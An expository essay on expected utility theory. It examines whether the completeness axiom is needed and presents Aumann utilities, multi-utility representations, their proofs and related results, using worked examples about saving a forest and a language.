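# The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and whether a utility function over possible worlds needs completeness

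## Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. According to the theory, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an option's expected utility as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much the agent prefers it to the alternatives.

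*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, derived utilities from an agent's preferences between gambles. If the preferences satisfy a few conditions, called axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles exactly as the agent does. One axiom, completeness, requires that for every pair of gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. These pairs include possible worlds, complete histories of everything, that nobody will ever be able to choose between. Must an agent be able to rank such worlds to have a utility function?

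According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in many everyday cases we neither have complete preferences nor need them. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to agents with complete preferences, and to judge whether that condition could be dropped, we need to see how the proof uses it.

### Worlds, outcomes and lotteries

A possible world is a complete description of one way everything might be, past, present and future. Most of the details in it make no difference to a given agent's preferences, and an outcome is what remains of the world when those details are removed. Formally, a function maps each world to its outcome. For nearly everyone, two worlds that differ only in the order in which raindrops hit an empty car park have the same outcome.

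This definition puts no limit on what an agent may care about, so preferences that seem inconsistent can turn out to be consistent when outcomes are described in more detail. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise about Maurice, who prefers Rome to the mountains because mountains frighten him, home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains to home because he thinks staying home is cowardly. His preferences form a cycle only if being at home is the same outcome whichever trip he turned down. If "at home, having turned down the mountains" and "at home, having turned down Rome" are different outcomes, since only the first involves cowardice, there is no cycle.

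The repair has two drawbacks. If every difference between two situations could count as a difference of outcome, an observer could reconcile any series of choices with the axioms. Each finer division of outcomes also adds pairs that the agent has to rank. Maurice's other preferences happen to settle which way of being at home he likes better, but nothing guarantees this in general, and many of the added pairs are choices no one will ever offer him.

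Agents rarely know which outcome an action will bring about, so the theory concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery p assigns each outcome x a probability p(x) of zero or more, and the probabilities sum to 1. The number of outcomes is finite here to keep the mathematics simple. A certain outcome is also a lottery, one that gives that outcome probability 1. For a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1 − α)q of two lotteries p and q is the lottery that gives each outcome x probability αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x). In a three-outcome example from Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), mixing (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with weight 0.6 on the first gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

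The basic relation between lotteries is "at least as good as", written ≽. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to define strict preference and indifference in the usual way. An agent strictly prefers p to q (p ≻ q) when p ≽ q holds and q ≽ p does not, and is indifferent between them (p ~ q) when both hold. These definitions also allow a case in which neither p ≽ q nor q ≽ p holds.

The set-up assumes, before any axiom is stated, that two gambles are the same lottery if they give the same outcomes the same probabilities. Suppose one gamble pays if two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads, and another pays the same prize if a wheel stops on a marked quarter of its rim. These count as one lottery, so the agent cannot prefer one gamble to the other. This assumption is substantial but often unnamed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states it as a separate axiom, Reduction of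 compound lotteries. Someone who enjoys the suspense of the second toss seems to violate it. The defence is the same as in Maurice's case. If suspense matters to the agent, it belongs in the outcome, and the two gambles no longer have the same outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach also takes the probabilities as given, so anyone who wants to infer utilities from an agent's choices has to assume that the agent's degrees of belief match the stated chances.

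### The axioms

Completeness requires that for any two lotteries p and q, either p ≽ q or q ≽ p (or both). It rules out incomparability, where neither holds. Even three outcomes generate infinitely many lotteries, so the condition covers more comparisons than any agent could make one at a time.

Transitivity is the condition that if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r. Strict preference and indifference are then also transitive, and if p ≻ q and q ~ r, then p ≻ r.

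Independence concerns mixtures. For any lotteries p, q and r, and any α strictly between 0 and 1,

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

The independence axiom requires an agent that thinks p at least as good as q to keep that ranking when each is mixed with the same chance of a third outcome r. For example, it must think a 40% chance of r and a 60% chance of p at least as good as a 40% chance of r and a 60% chance of q. The main argument for this is that a lottery's outcomes are mutually exclusive. A right shoe makes a left shoe more valuable because one can own both, but a lottery between p and r never delivers both, so r cannot complement p. The economist Paul Samuelson doubted the axiom until 1950, when, by his own account, much brooding over the words "mutually exclusive" convinced him.

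Von Neumann and Morgenstern relied on independence without ever stating it. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) traces how it got into their theorem. The 1944 book mixes indifference classes, which are sets of equally good lotteries. This makes sense only if replacing a lottery in a mixture with an equally good one never changes how good the mixture is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern drew an analogy with mass, where replacing one of two joined objects with another of equal mass leaves the total mass unchanged. Fishburn and Wakker point out that experience firmly supports this claim about mass but not the corresponding claim about preferences, and many experiments count against the latter as a description of people's preferences. The axiom first appeared in print in 1950, in papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash in the same issue of *Econometrica*.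 *Nash Was a First to Axiomatize Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt et al., 2016) examines how much of the credit for priority belongs to Nash and whether he discovered the axiom on his own.

Fishburn and Wakker also distinguish versions of independence for indifference, weak preference and strict preference. The three are equivalent given suitable ordering and continuity conditions, so a theorist who gives up completeness cannot assume the equivalence.

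The remaining axiom, continuity, excludes outcomes so good or so bad that the smallest chance of them outweighs everything else. If p ≻ q ≻ r, there are numbers α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that

αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.

Suppose r is a catastrophe, q an ordinary day and p a slightly better day. An agent that prefers getting q for certain to any gamble between p and r, however small the chance of r, violates the continuity axiom.

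Both preferences in "p ≻ q ≻ r" must be strict. Li formalized the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, but Li's version of continuity allows q to be exactly as good as p. If q is p itself and p ≻ r, this version requires some mixture of p and r to be better than p, but independence requires p to be better than any such mixture. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy Li's axioms together, so the code does not verify the ordinary theorem. The order of steps in Li's proof is still the usual one and a good guide to what each axiom contributes.

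### From the axioms to a utility function

Take an agent that cares about a single thing, the fate of a particular forest, and for which there are three outcomes: all of the forest survives (B), half of it survives (M), or none of it does (W). Completeness and transitivity guarantee that the agent can put the three in order. Suppose the order is B ≻ M ≻ W. (An agent indifferent between all three assigns them the same utility, and there is nothing more to find.)

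The method starts by setting two utilities arbitrarily, u(B) = 1 and u(W) = 0, much as the maker of a thermometer chooses numbers for the freezing and boiling points of water. We then need to find u(M).

L(α) denotes the lottery that gives B with probability α and W otherwise. Independence implies that a higher α is always better. For example, L(0.7) and L(0.3) share a 0.3 chance of B and a 0.3 chance of W. The remaining 0.4 goes to B in L(0.7) and to W in L(0.3). Since B ≻ W, independence gives L(0.7) ≻ L(0.3). The same reasoning works for any two values of α.

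At α = 0 the agent prefers M to L(α), and at α = 1 it prefers L(α) to M. By transitivity, if L(α) is better than M, so is every lottery with a higher α. Let α\* be the boundary above which the lottery is better. L(α\*) cannot be better than M, because by continuity a slightly smaller α would also be better, and the boundary would lie lower. It cannot be worse either, because a slightly larger α would also be worse, and the boundary would lie higher. So L(α\*) is neither better nor worse than M. Completeness is needed again to conclude that the two are equally good, which gives L(α\*) ~ M and u(M) = α\*. No other value works, since a higher α is always strictly better.

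Suppose that α\* = 0.6. The agent is then indifferent between certainly saving half of the forest and a gamble with a 60% chance of saving all of it and a 40% chance of losing it. Take a lottery p with probability 0.2 of B, 0.5 of M and 0.3 of W. By independence, the agent can put L(0.6) in the place of M without making p better or worse. The 0.5 chance of M becomes a 0.3 chance of B and a 0.2 chance of W. Adding up the branches, which is where the assumption that only probabilities matter comes in, leaves a 0.5 chance of B and a 0.5 chance of W. So p ~ L(0.5), and 0.5 is also the expected utility of p:

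0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5.

Every lottery reduces in this way to some L(α), where α is its expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher α. A lottery q that gives B with probability 0.45 and W otherwise has expected utility 0.45. The agent prefers p to q, although q offers more than twice the chance of saving the whole forest.

Other starting numbers would work equally well. If B is assigned 100 and W 20, the utility of M must be 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, because the agent is indifferent between M and L(0.6). The expected utilities of p and q are then 60 and 56, so p still ranks above q. In general, if u represents the preferences, so does any function au + b with a greater than 0. No other function does, because once B and W have their numbers, the indifference between M and L(0.6) leaves only one number for M. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same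 way. Twenty degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as ten, because the ratio changes when they are converted to 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Ratios between differences of temperature don't change, and neither do ratios between differences of utility.

A utility function can put the three outcomes in the right order and still rank the lotteries wrongly. Squaring the original utilities leaves B at 1 and W at 0 and moves M to 0.36, which preserves the order, but p now scores 0.38 against 0.45 for q, so the preference reverses. The theorem shows that choices between lotteries reveal how far apart the outcomes lie as well as their order, as Frank Ramsey had already seen in 1926. Economists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that choices can reveal only the order, which is true of choices between sure things.

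The converse of the theorem also holds. If an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of one utility function, its preferences satisfy all four axioms. They satisfy completeness because, of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other. An agent with a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense therefore ranks every pair of outcomes, including those it will never choose between. So a utility function in this strict sense needs completeness by definition. It remains open whether a looser kind of utility function would be enough, and whether a rational agent needs the strict kind.

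### Indifference and gaps

A second agent satisfies every axiom except completeness. It prefers L(α) to M when α is above 0.7, prefers M to L(α) when α is below 0.5, and has no preference in between. For at least one of L(0.55) and L(0.65), this lack of preference is a preferential gap rather than indifference. The agent prefers L(0.65) to L(0.55), but if it were indifferent between M and each of them, transitivity would make it indifferent between the two. No single number is the utility of M for this agent, but a set of utility functions that give M values from 0.5 to 0.7 can describe its preferences.

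The same reasoning yields a general test, the small-improvement test, which does not depend on lotteries. Suppose an agent has no preference between two possible worlds. In one, an old forest survives and a minority language dies out, and in the other, the language survives and the forest does not. Now improve the forest world slightly by adding a grove of trees that the agent values. If the agent was indifferent between the original worlds, it will prefer the improved forest world to the language world. If it still has no preference between them, its original lack of preference was a gap rather than indifference.

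This inference depends on transitivity. Someone convinced that preferences must be complete could accept the same three responses, describe the agent as indifferent in both comparisons, and conclude that its preferences are intransitive. The test shows that an agent with these attitudes violates at least one of completeness and transitivity, but deciding which requires a further argument.

Whether completeness holds also depends on what a preference is. If preferences are simply choices or dispositions to choose, as in the "revealed preference" theory popular among economists, then completeness holds automatically, provided the agent has to choose something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* contrasts this with the view that a preference is a mental attitude, usually a judgement that one option is better or more desirable than another. On that view, completeness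 is open to doubt. But if preferences are choices, they can violate transitivity instead. Suppose the agent has no preference between the language world and either forest world, and picks the plain forest world over the language world on one occasion and the language world over the improved forest world on another. An observer who reads each pick as a preference has to conclude, by transitivity, that the plain forest world is at least as good as the improved one, which the agent denies.

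### The theorem, the norm and the computation

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a mathematical result, so no fact about how anyone behaves could refute it. If an agent violates one of the axioms, the theorem does not apply to that agent.

The claim that rational agents satisfy the axioms is a separate claim about rationality. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses it as a premise in an argument for maximising expected utility, and nearly all of the argument's normative content is in that premise. If utility is defined as the number that von Neumann's method yields, an agent that satisfies the axioms necessarily ranks lotteries by expected utility, so the advice to maximise it adds nothing to the advice to satisfy the axioms. Experiments bear on the claim about rationality only indirectly, because the fact that expected utility theory predicts many real decisions badly does not settle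 whether people ought to decide by it. Advocates of the axioms have relied instead on arguments about what happens to agents that violate them, above all the money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept. Such an argument might succeed for transitivity and fail for completeness, so there is no reason to accept or reject all four axioms together.

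The textbook's argument also assumes that the function from the theorem is the agent's true utility function. Fishburn and Wakker note a long dispute over whether von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers measure strength of preference or are a new kind of quantity. If asked how strongly it wants each outcome, the agent with the forest might put the middle one a third of the way from worst to best, even though its choices between lotteries still give 0.6. The theorem gives no reason to call either number a mistake, because it connects 0.6 with the gambles the agent accepts and doesn't cover ratings of how strongly the agent wants each outcome.

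The theorem does not require an agent to compute utilities. An agent could satisfy every axiom by habit, by instinct or by consulting an enormous table, and the utility function would describe its preferences equally well. Similarly, an agent can satisfy completeness without having considered, or stored a verdict on, two worlds that nobody will ever choose between. Its other attitudes only need to determine how the worlds compare, as three numbers determine every comparison between the infinitely many lotteries over the fate of the forest. The agent's preferences are incomplete if nothing in its attitudes determines the comparison, and further calculation would not change that.

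## The theorems without completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, they granted that a person may sometimes be unable to decide between two alternatives. They wrote that a mathematical theory would still be possible but would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", in which each lottery has a list of numbers instead of a single one. They thought this more complicated and less satisfactory than the standard theory, and did not develop it.

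The mathematician Robert Aumann began research on the problem in 1962. He considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms and found it hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality, partly because it requires decisions about situations nobody will ever face. He guessed that von Neumann and Morgenstern had meant to assign each lottery a point in a space of several dimensions, where some pairs of points have no ranking, but he could not see how to do this. His own theorem used a single utility function with weaker requirements.

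### One function that respects every preference

Write u(p) for the expected value of a utility function u under the lottery p. In the standard theorem, p ≽ q holds if and only if u(p) ≥ u(q). Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, dropped completeness and showed that, with finitely many outcomes, the remaining axioms still guarantee a function u such that

if p ≻ q, then u(p) > u(q), and if p ~ q, then u(p) = u(q).

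Economists now call such a function an Aumann utility. The implications hold in only one direction, so if u(p) is greater than u(q), the agent may prefer p or have no preference between the two.

Suppose an agent cares about an old forest and a minority language. Both survive in outcome A, only the language survives in B, and neither survives in C. The agent ranks A best and C worst, and L(α) is again the lottery that gives A with probability α and C otherwise. The agent prefers L(α) to B when α is 0.7 or more, prefers B to L(α) when α is 0.4 or less, and has no preference in between. Its only other preferences are those that follow from these by the axioms.

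If u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, any value of u(B) strictly between 0.4 and 0.7 gives an Aumann utility. With u(B) = 0.55, for example, both L(0.6) and L(0.8) have a higher expected utility than B. The agent prefers L(0.8) to B but has no preference between L(0.6) and B, and the function does not distinguish these cases. The function is also not unique. Setting u(B) to 0.5 or 0.65 would also work, and no change of scale turns one of these functions into another, because they all assign the same values to A and C.

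Each Aumann utility defines a completion, a complete ordering that keeps all of the agent's preferences and fills the gaps. If u(B) is 0.55, the completion makes the agent indifferent between B and L(0.55) and turns the other gaps between B and the lotteries L(p) into preferences. Setting u(B) to 0.4 or 0.7 doesn't give a completion. At 0.7, for example, B and L(0.7) would tie, although the agent prefers L(0.7).

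A completion is enough for making an acceptable choice. If the agent picks an available lottery with the highest expected value on some Aumann utility, its choice is always maximal, meaning that it strictly prefers no available alternative, because a preferred alternative would have had a higher expected utility. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren 2012) cites this as the main merit of Aumann's approach. The approach's weakness is that the agent's preferences can't be recovered from the utility function. An observer who knew only that u(B) = 0.55 could not tell whether the agent's preferences were complete.

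Aumann (1964) published a correction under the same title. Theorem B of the original paper is false as stated, but it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if either of two stronger conditions replaces the paper's Archimedean assumption, its version of continuity. Theorem C needs a corresponding repair. The correction affects whether every maximal option maximises some Aumann utility, which depends on the shape of the set of options. It does not affect the existence of an Aumann utility.

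### A set of functions

In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001; journal version 2004) turned the idea of many-dimensional utility into a theorem. The theorem replaces a single utility function that respects the agent's preferences with a set of functions that determines them exactly. The full proof is in a September 2002 draft that has the same title and abstract but lists its author as Manolo Sr. (2002).

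The theorem keeps transitivity and independence, and it replaces completeness with the much weaker condition that every lottery is at least as good as itself. It also needs a closed form of continuity. If one sequence of lotteries p₁, p₂, p₃, … approaches p, another sequence q₁, q₂, q₃, … approaches q, and each pₙ is at least as good as the matching qₙ, then p ≽ q. In the example, L(0.71), L(0.701), L(0.7001) and so on are all at least as good as B, so L(0.7) must be too. Preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

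p ≽ q if and only if u(p) ≥ u(q) for every u in U.

This is a multi-utility representation. In *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (2014), Danan, Gajdos and Tallon credit the version for finitely many outcomes to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok and to a 1998 working paper by Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells.

Two functions are enough to represent the preferences of the agent with the forest and the language. Both give A the value 1 and C the value 0, but u₁(B) is 0.4 and u₂(B) is 0.7. L(α) scores α on both functions. When α is at least 0.7, L(α) scores at least as high as B on both functions and strictly higher on u₁, so the agent strictly prefers L(α). When α is at most 0.4, B scores at least as high on both and strictly higher on u₂, so the agent strictly prefers B. For any α in between, L(α) scores higher than B on u₁ and lower on u₂, so the two are incomparable. Indifference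 would require equal scores on both functions, which B and L(α) never have.

Independence preserves incomparability under mixing, just as it preserves preferences. For example, mixing each of L(0.5) and B evenly with C gives scores of (0.25, 0.25) and (0.2, 0.35), and the two mixtures are still incomparable.

A larger set of functions generally leaves more lotteries incomparable. An agent whose only settled view about money is that more is better prefers one lottery to another if the first gives at least as high a chance of reaching every sum, and a higher chance of reaching some. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance, and Manolo Sr. uses it as an example of a preference relation that the standard theory excludes. The relation's multi-utility representation is the set of all increasing functions of money. This agent can't compare a certain 50 dollars with an even chance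 of 100 dollars or nothing, because functions that rise more from 0 to 50 dollars than from 50 to 100 rank the certain sum higher, while functions that rise less over the first 50 rank the gamble higher.

The set U is unique in a weaker sense than a single utility function. Multiplying any function in U by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the preferences unchanged, and so does including the sum of two functions already in the set. The uniqueness theorem in the same draft shows that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same collection of functions through these operations and taking limits. If U has a single member, the theorem reduces to the familiar result that u is unique up to a change of scale and starting point. If U has several, each can have its own scale. The number of functions in U therefore doesn't measure how many points of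 view the agent has. Adding a third function with u(B) = 0.5 to the example changes nothing, because that function is two thirds of u₁ plus one third of u₂.

The same mathematics describes a committee that acts only when its members are unanimous, which is one reason economists study incomplete preferences. But the theorem doesn't require the utility functions to correspond to separate parts of the agent.

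### The proof for finitely many outcomes

With n outcomes, a lottery is a list of n probabilities. The difference p − q between two lotteries is a list of n numbers that sum to zero, and each number is the change in one outcome's probability when p replaces q. If the outcomes are in the order A, B, C, replacing B with L(0.7) gives the difference (0.7, −1, 0.3).

The proof first establishes that the agent's verdict on p and q depends only on their difference. Suppose that p − q = r − s and that r ≽ s. Rearranging gives p + s = q + r, so an even mixture of p and s is the very same lottery as an even mixture of q and r. Because r ≽ s, independence makes the mixture of q and r at least as good as an even mixture of q and s. Therefore

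½p + ½s ≽ ½q + ½s,

and independence allows us to remove the common half, which leaves p ≽ q. Uneven mixtures extend the argument to differences that are positive multiples of each other.

Removing the common half relies on the "if" part of the independence axiom. Manolo Sr. assumes only the other part, that adding a common component preserves a ranking, and derives the "if" part using closed continuity. Suppose p is ranked over q when each has the same positive share of a mixture with r. By closed continuity, there is a largest share α at which this ranking holds. Applying independence twice extends the ranking from α to 2α/(1 + α), for example from one half to two thirds. Since 2α/(1 + α) is greater than α whenever α is below 1, the largest share must be 1, so p is ranked over q without r.

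The differences p − q for which p ≽ q, together with all their positive multiples, form a cone, meaning a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members. The cone is also convex, because it contains the sum of any two such differences. If p ≽ q and r ≽ s, then independence gives ½p + ½r ≽ ½q + ½r and ½q + ½r ≽ ½q + ½s, so ½p + ½r ≽ ½q + ½s by transitivity. The difference between these last two lotteries is half the sum of p − q and r − s, so the cone contains the sum as well.

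Closed continuity ensures that the cone contains its boundary. Any difference is a multiple of the difference between two lotteries that have no outcomes in common. When a sequence of differences in the cone converges, we can therefore find pairs of such lotteries that also converge, and the axiom implies that their limits are ranked the same way.

For the agent with the forest and the language, the cone is a wedge in the plane of lists of three numbers that sum to zero. One edge is (−0.4, 1, −0.6), the difference made by replacing L(0.4) with B. The other is (0.7, −1, 0.3), the difference made by replacing B with L(0.7). Each of the agent's preferences is a combination of these two. Their sum is (0.3, 0, −0.3), which is 0.3 times the difference between A and C, so the preference for A over C follows from the two judgements about B.

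The utility functions come from outside the wedge. Suppose that p ≽ q does not hold. Then p − q lies outside the cone, and because the cone is closed and convex, the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a flat boundary through the origin with the whole cone on one side and p − q strictly on the other. In the plane of the example, the boundary is a straight line. In general it consists of all the differences d that satisfy

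u(x₁)d(x₁) + u(x₂)d(x₂) + … + u(xₙ)d(xₙ) = 0

for some list of numbers u(x₁), …, u(xₙ). This list is a utility function, and the left-hand side is the change in expected utility that d produces. The change is zero or positive for every difference in the cone, so u respects all of the agent's weak preferences. For p − q it is negative, so u(p) < u(q).

Let U be the set of all functions whose expected value never falls when the agent moves to a lottery it finds at least as good. If p ≽ q, every function in U gives p at least as high an expected value as q. If p ≽ q does not hold, the separating boundary defines a function in U that gives p a lower expected value than q. These two facts together prove the theorem. In the example, the lines along the two edges of the wedge correspond to u₁ and u₂, and the other functions in U add no information. With four or more outcomes the cone may be round,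 and then no finite set of functions is enough, even though the number of outcomes is finite.

Completeness requires that for every difference d, either d or −d belongs to the cone. A wedge meets this requirement only if it is a half-plane (or the whole plane, if the agent is indifferent between all lotteries). A half-plane has one boundary line, which gives one utility function. Danan and colleagues state that, given the other axioms, preferences are complete if and only if a single function can represent them. So completeness makes the utility function unique. The other axioms link preferences to expected values, and an agent that doesn't rank some pairs of possible worlds can still be described exactly in terms of utility.

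### Which options a weighted utility can find

An agent with one utility function chooses the option with the highest expected utility, but if it has several functions, there may be no option that is best on all of them. The natural extension is to choose a maximal option, of which there may be many. An obvious way to try to compute them is to maximise a weighted average of the functions.

Three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two utility functions. All three are maximal, because in each pair the first function favours one option and the second favours the other. If the first function has weight w, between 0 and 1, and the second has weight 1 − w, the weighted scores are w, 1 − w and 0.4. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or more, so an agent that maximises a weighted average would never pick the third option, although an agent that chooses any maximal option might.

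If the agent can toss a fair coin between the first two options, the third option is no longer maximal. The coin toss scores (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than (0.4, 0.4) on both functions, so the agent prefers the toss. Oddly, it prefers the toss to the third option without preferring either of the toss's possible outcomes to the third option. Evren discusses a stricter standard of choice that rules out an option whenever some mixture of the available options is better, even if the mixture is unavailable. That standard seems hard to defend for an agent with no coin, because the only alternatives to the third option are then the first and the second, and the agent prefers neither to the third.

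A general theorem applies when the agent can randomise freely. A set of lotteries is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Suppose that finitely many functions u₁, …, uₙ represent the agent's preferences and that the set of available lotteries is convex. If p is maximal in that set, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative and not all zero, such that p has the highest value of

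w₁u₁(p) + w₂u₂(p) + … + wₙuₙ(p)

among the available lotteries.

The reason is again geometric. With two functions, we can plot each available lottery by its two scores. The plotted set is convex because a mixture's scores are weighted averages of its components' scores. No available lottery lies both above and to the right of p, since the agent would strictly prefer it. The region above and to the right of p is also convex and does not overlap the plotted set, so a straight line through p separates the two. The slope of this line gives the weights. Welfare economists use the same method, with one function for each consumer, to find allocations where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

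The weights don't measure how important each function is to the agent. Each function in the set can have its own scale, so multiplying u₂ by 10 leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but it can change which option ranks first under equal weights.

Weights of zero cause a further difficulty. If every weight is positive, any lottery that maximises the weighted average is maximal, because a lottery preferred to it would score at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. This argument fails if a weight is zero. In the forest and language example, putting all the weight on u₂ makes B and L(0.7) tie, although the agent strictly prefers L(0.7).

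Requiring positive weights would avoid such ties, but some maximal options would then never be chosen. Suppose the scores of the available lotteries fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The option at (1, 0) is maximal, since no other point in the disc scores as much as 1 on the first function. Yet any positive weight on the second function gives some point slightly further up the rim a higher weighted average. This cannot happen when the set has flat faces and finitely many corners, as it does when the agent has a finite list of options and may randomise between them. Evren credits Aumann's papers of 1962 and 1964 together with showing that every maximal lottery in such a set maximises the expected value of some function that respects all strict preferences. For curved sets, a 1953 theorem by Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell gives conditions under which maximising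 with positive weights yields options arbitrarily close to every maximal one.

By changing the continuity axiom, Evren obtains an exact match between maximal options and utility functions. The new axiom requires strict preferences to survive any small enough change in the lotteries, a condition that an incomplete preference cannot satisfy alongside closed continuity except in trivial cases. With independence and a condition on indifference, it yields a set U for which

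p ≻ q if and only if u(p) > u(q) for every u in U.

The set U can be convex, and it is compact, which roughly means closed and bounded. In any convex set of lotteries, the maximal ones are then exactly those that maximise the expected value of some function in U. However, p can be at least as good as q on every function, and better on all but one, without the agent preferring p. If u₁ and u₂ are both in U, the agent no longer prefers L(0.7) to B, because they tie on u₂. Evren accepts that this is a disadvantage if we are asking what the agent ought to prefer, but thinks it is reasonable to accept it in return for a method of calculation.

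Weighted sums also appear when combining the preferences of several people. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society all satisfy the four axioms, and society finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every individual does, then society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones. Danan and colleagues extended the result to incomplete preferences, where each individual has a set of utility functions and so does society. Under a technical condition on the individual sets, society respects unanimous preferences if and only if each of its functions is a weighted sum that takes one function from each individual, plus a constant. Society's preferences can be complete even when no individual's are, if it uses a single function for each person and a single list of weights. They can also be incomplete when every individual's are complete,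 if society allows more than one list of weights.

### Infinitely many outcomes

Possible worlds can differ in quantities that vary continuously, such as the area of a forest or the date on which a language dies out, so a finite list of outcomes may be too short. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved their theorem for any compact set of outcomes. The sums of money from 0 to 1 million dollars form such a set, but it would not be compact if the sums had no upper limit. The standard theorem covers a wider class of outcome spaces. Manolo Sr. describes extending the Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok theorem to that class as an open problem, because an essential step of the proof, showing that the cone is closed, fails there.

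Under closed continuity, an Aumann utility always exists if the set of outcomes is compact, so the preferences can still be completed. Aumann had been pessimistic about infinitely many outcomes. The construction in the same draft picks a sequence of functions from U that together determine the preferences, scales each one down so that the total stays finite, and adds them up. If one lottery is strictly preferred to another, at least one term of the sum is higher for it and none is lower, so its total is higher.

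The reduction to a single weighted utility is less successful. Evren shows that when the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, some preferences with a multi-utility representation have maximal lotteries that do not maximise the expected value of any continuous function that respects strict preferences. The set of all lotteries is convex, so an inability to randomise does not explain the failure. The maximal lotteries for which the reduction fails can even be dense, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any lottery.

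McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, studied a more general setting that assumes only that the agent's options can be mixed. Their basic continuity condition, mixture continuity, comes from a 1953 paper by Israel Herstein and John Milnor. It requires that for any p, q and r, the set of weights α at which αp + (1 − α)q is at least as good as r includes its end points, and likewise for the weights at which r is at least as good as the mixture. The dimension of the space is the number of independent directions in which options can differ, so the lotteries over n outcomes have dimension n − 1. Mixture continuity is enough for a multi-utility representation when the dimension is finite or countably infinite, but not when it is uncountable.

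The space of lotteries over a continuum of outcomes has uncountable dimension, even if each lottery involves only finitely many outcomes. An agent could therefore satisfy transitivity, independence and mixture continuity and still have preferences that no set of utility functions represents. If the preferences are also complete, a single utility function represents them in any dimension, by Herstein and Milnor's theorem.

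Stronger conditions solve part of the problem. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas prove that mixture continuity is enough when combined with a new axiom, countable domination, which limits how complicated the ordering can be. It is still not enough to require that, for any given option, the set of options at least as good and the set of options at most as good are both closed. They leave open whether the full closed form of continuity, which allows both options in a comparison to vary at once, would be enough.

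*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal 2025) applies the idea of a cone of preferences to rankings without lotteries. It treats each preference as a favourable trade, forms the cone of all combinations of such trades, and identifies the possible utility functions as those that give every trade in the cone a value of zero or more. With finitely many alternatives, one ranks at least as high as another exactly when every such function gives it at least as much utility, and linear programming can be used to compute with these functions. But a ranking without lotteries contains no information about how far apart the alternatives are in utility. For A ≻ B ≻ C, any three numbers in the right order are admissible, whereas the agent's attitudes to lotteries confined the utility of B to the range from 0.4 to 0.7.

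*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (Duarte, 2026) uses the finite-dimensional multi-utility theorem as the first step towards a theory of choice between acts whose consequences are quantum measurements. Under further conditions, each utility function corresponds to a probability distribution over states of the world paired with a quantum state, and an incomplete preference corresponds to a family of such pairs. One of the conditions is that the ranking of two consequences should not depend on the state of the world in which they occur. Requiring this of the agent's overall ranking is enough when preferences are complete, but when they are incomplete, the overall ranking can satisfy the condition while individual functions in the set violate it. Duarte therefore has to impose it on each function separately. Similarly, u₂ in the forest and language example does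 not reflect the agent's preference for L(0.7) over B, because it gives them equal values.

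## The theorems without continuity, independence or transitivity

Without completeness, an agent has a set of utility functions instead of one, but their expected values still determine its preferences. Dropping the other axioms one at a time shows what each contributes.

### One concern above another

In the earlier example of the forest and the language, both survive in outcome A, only the language survives in B, and neither survives in C. In a fourth outcome, D, only the forest survives. A new agent prefers whichever lottery gives the forest the better chance of survival, and considers the language only when the forest's chances are exactly equal.

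Let u₁ be 1 if the forest survives and 0 if it doesn't, and let u₂ do the same for the language. The outcomes score (1, 1) for A, (1, 0) for D, (0, 1) for B and (0, 0) for C. The agent compares lotteries by the first entry of their expected scores, and by the second only if the first entries are equal. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words. The agent prefers a lottery that scores (0.501, 0) to one that scores (0.5, 1), although the second is certain to save the language and the first is certain to lose it.

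These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but they violate continuity. The agent ranks D above B and B above C, so continuity requires some mixture of D and C to be worse than B. But a mixture that gives D with any probability β > 0 scores (β, 0), which beats B's score of (0, 1). The standard method of finding the utility of B therefore fails. The boundary between mixtures that are better than B and mixtures that are worse lies at β = 0, but the mixture at that point is C, which is worse than B. If C has utility 0, the utility of B would have to be positive but smaller than every positive real number.

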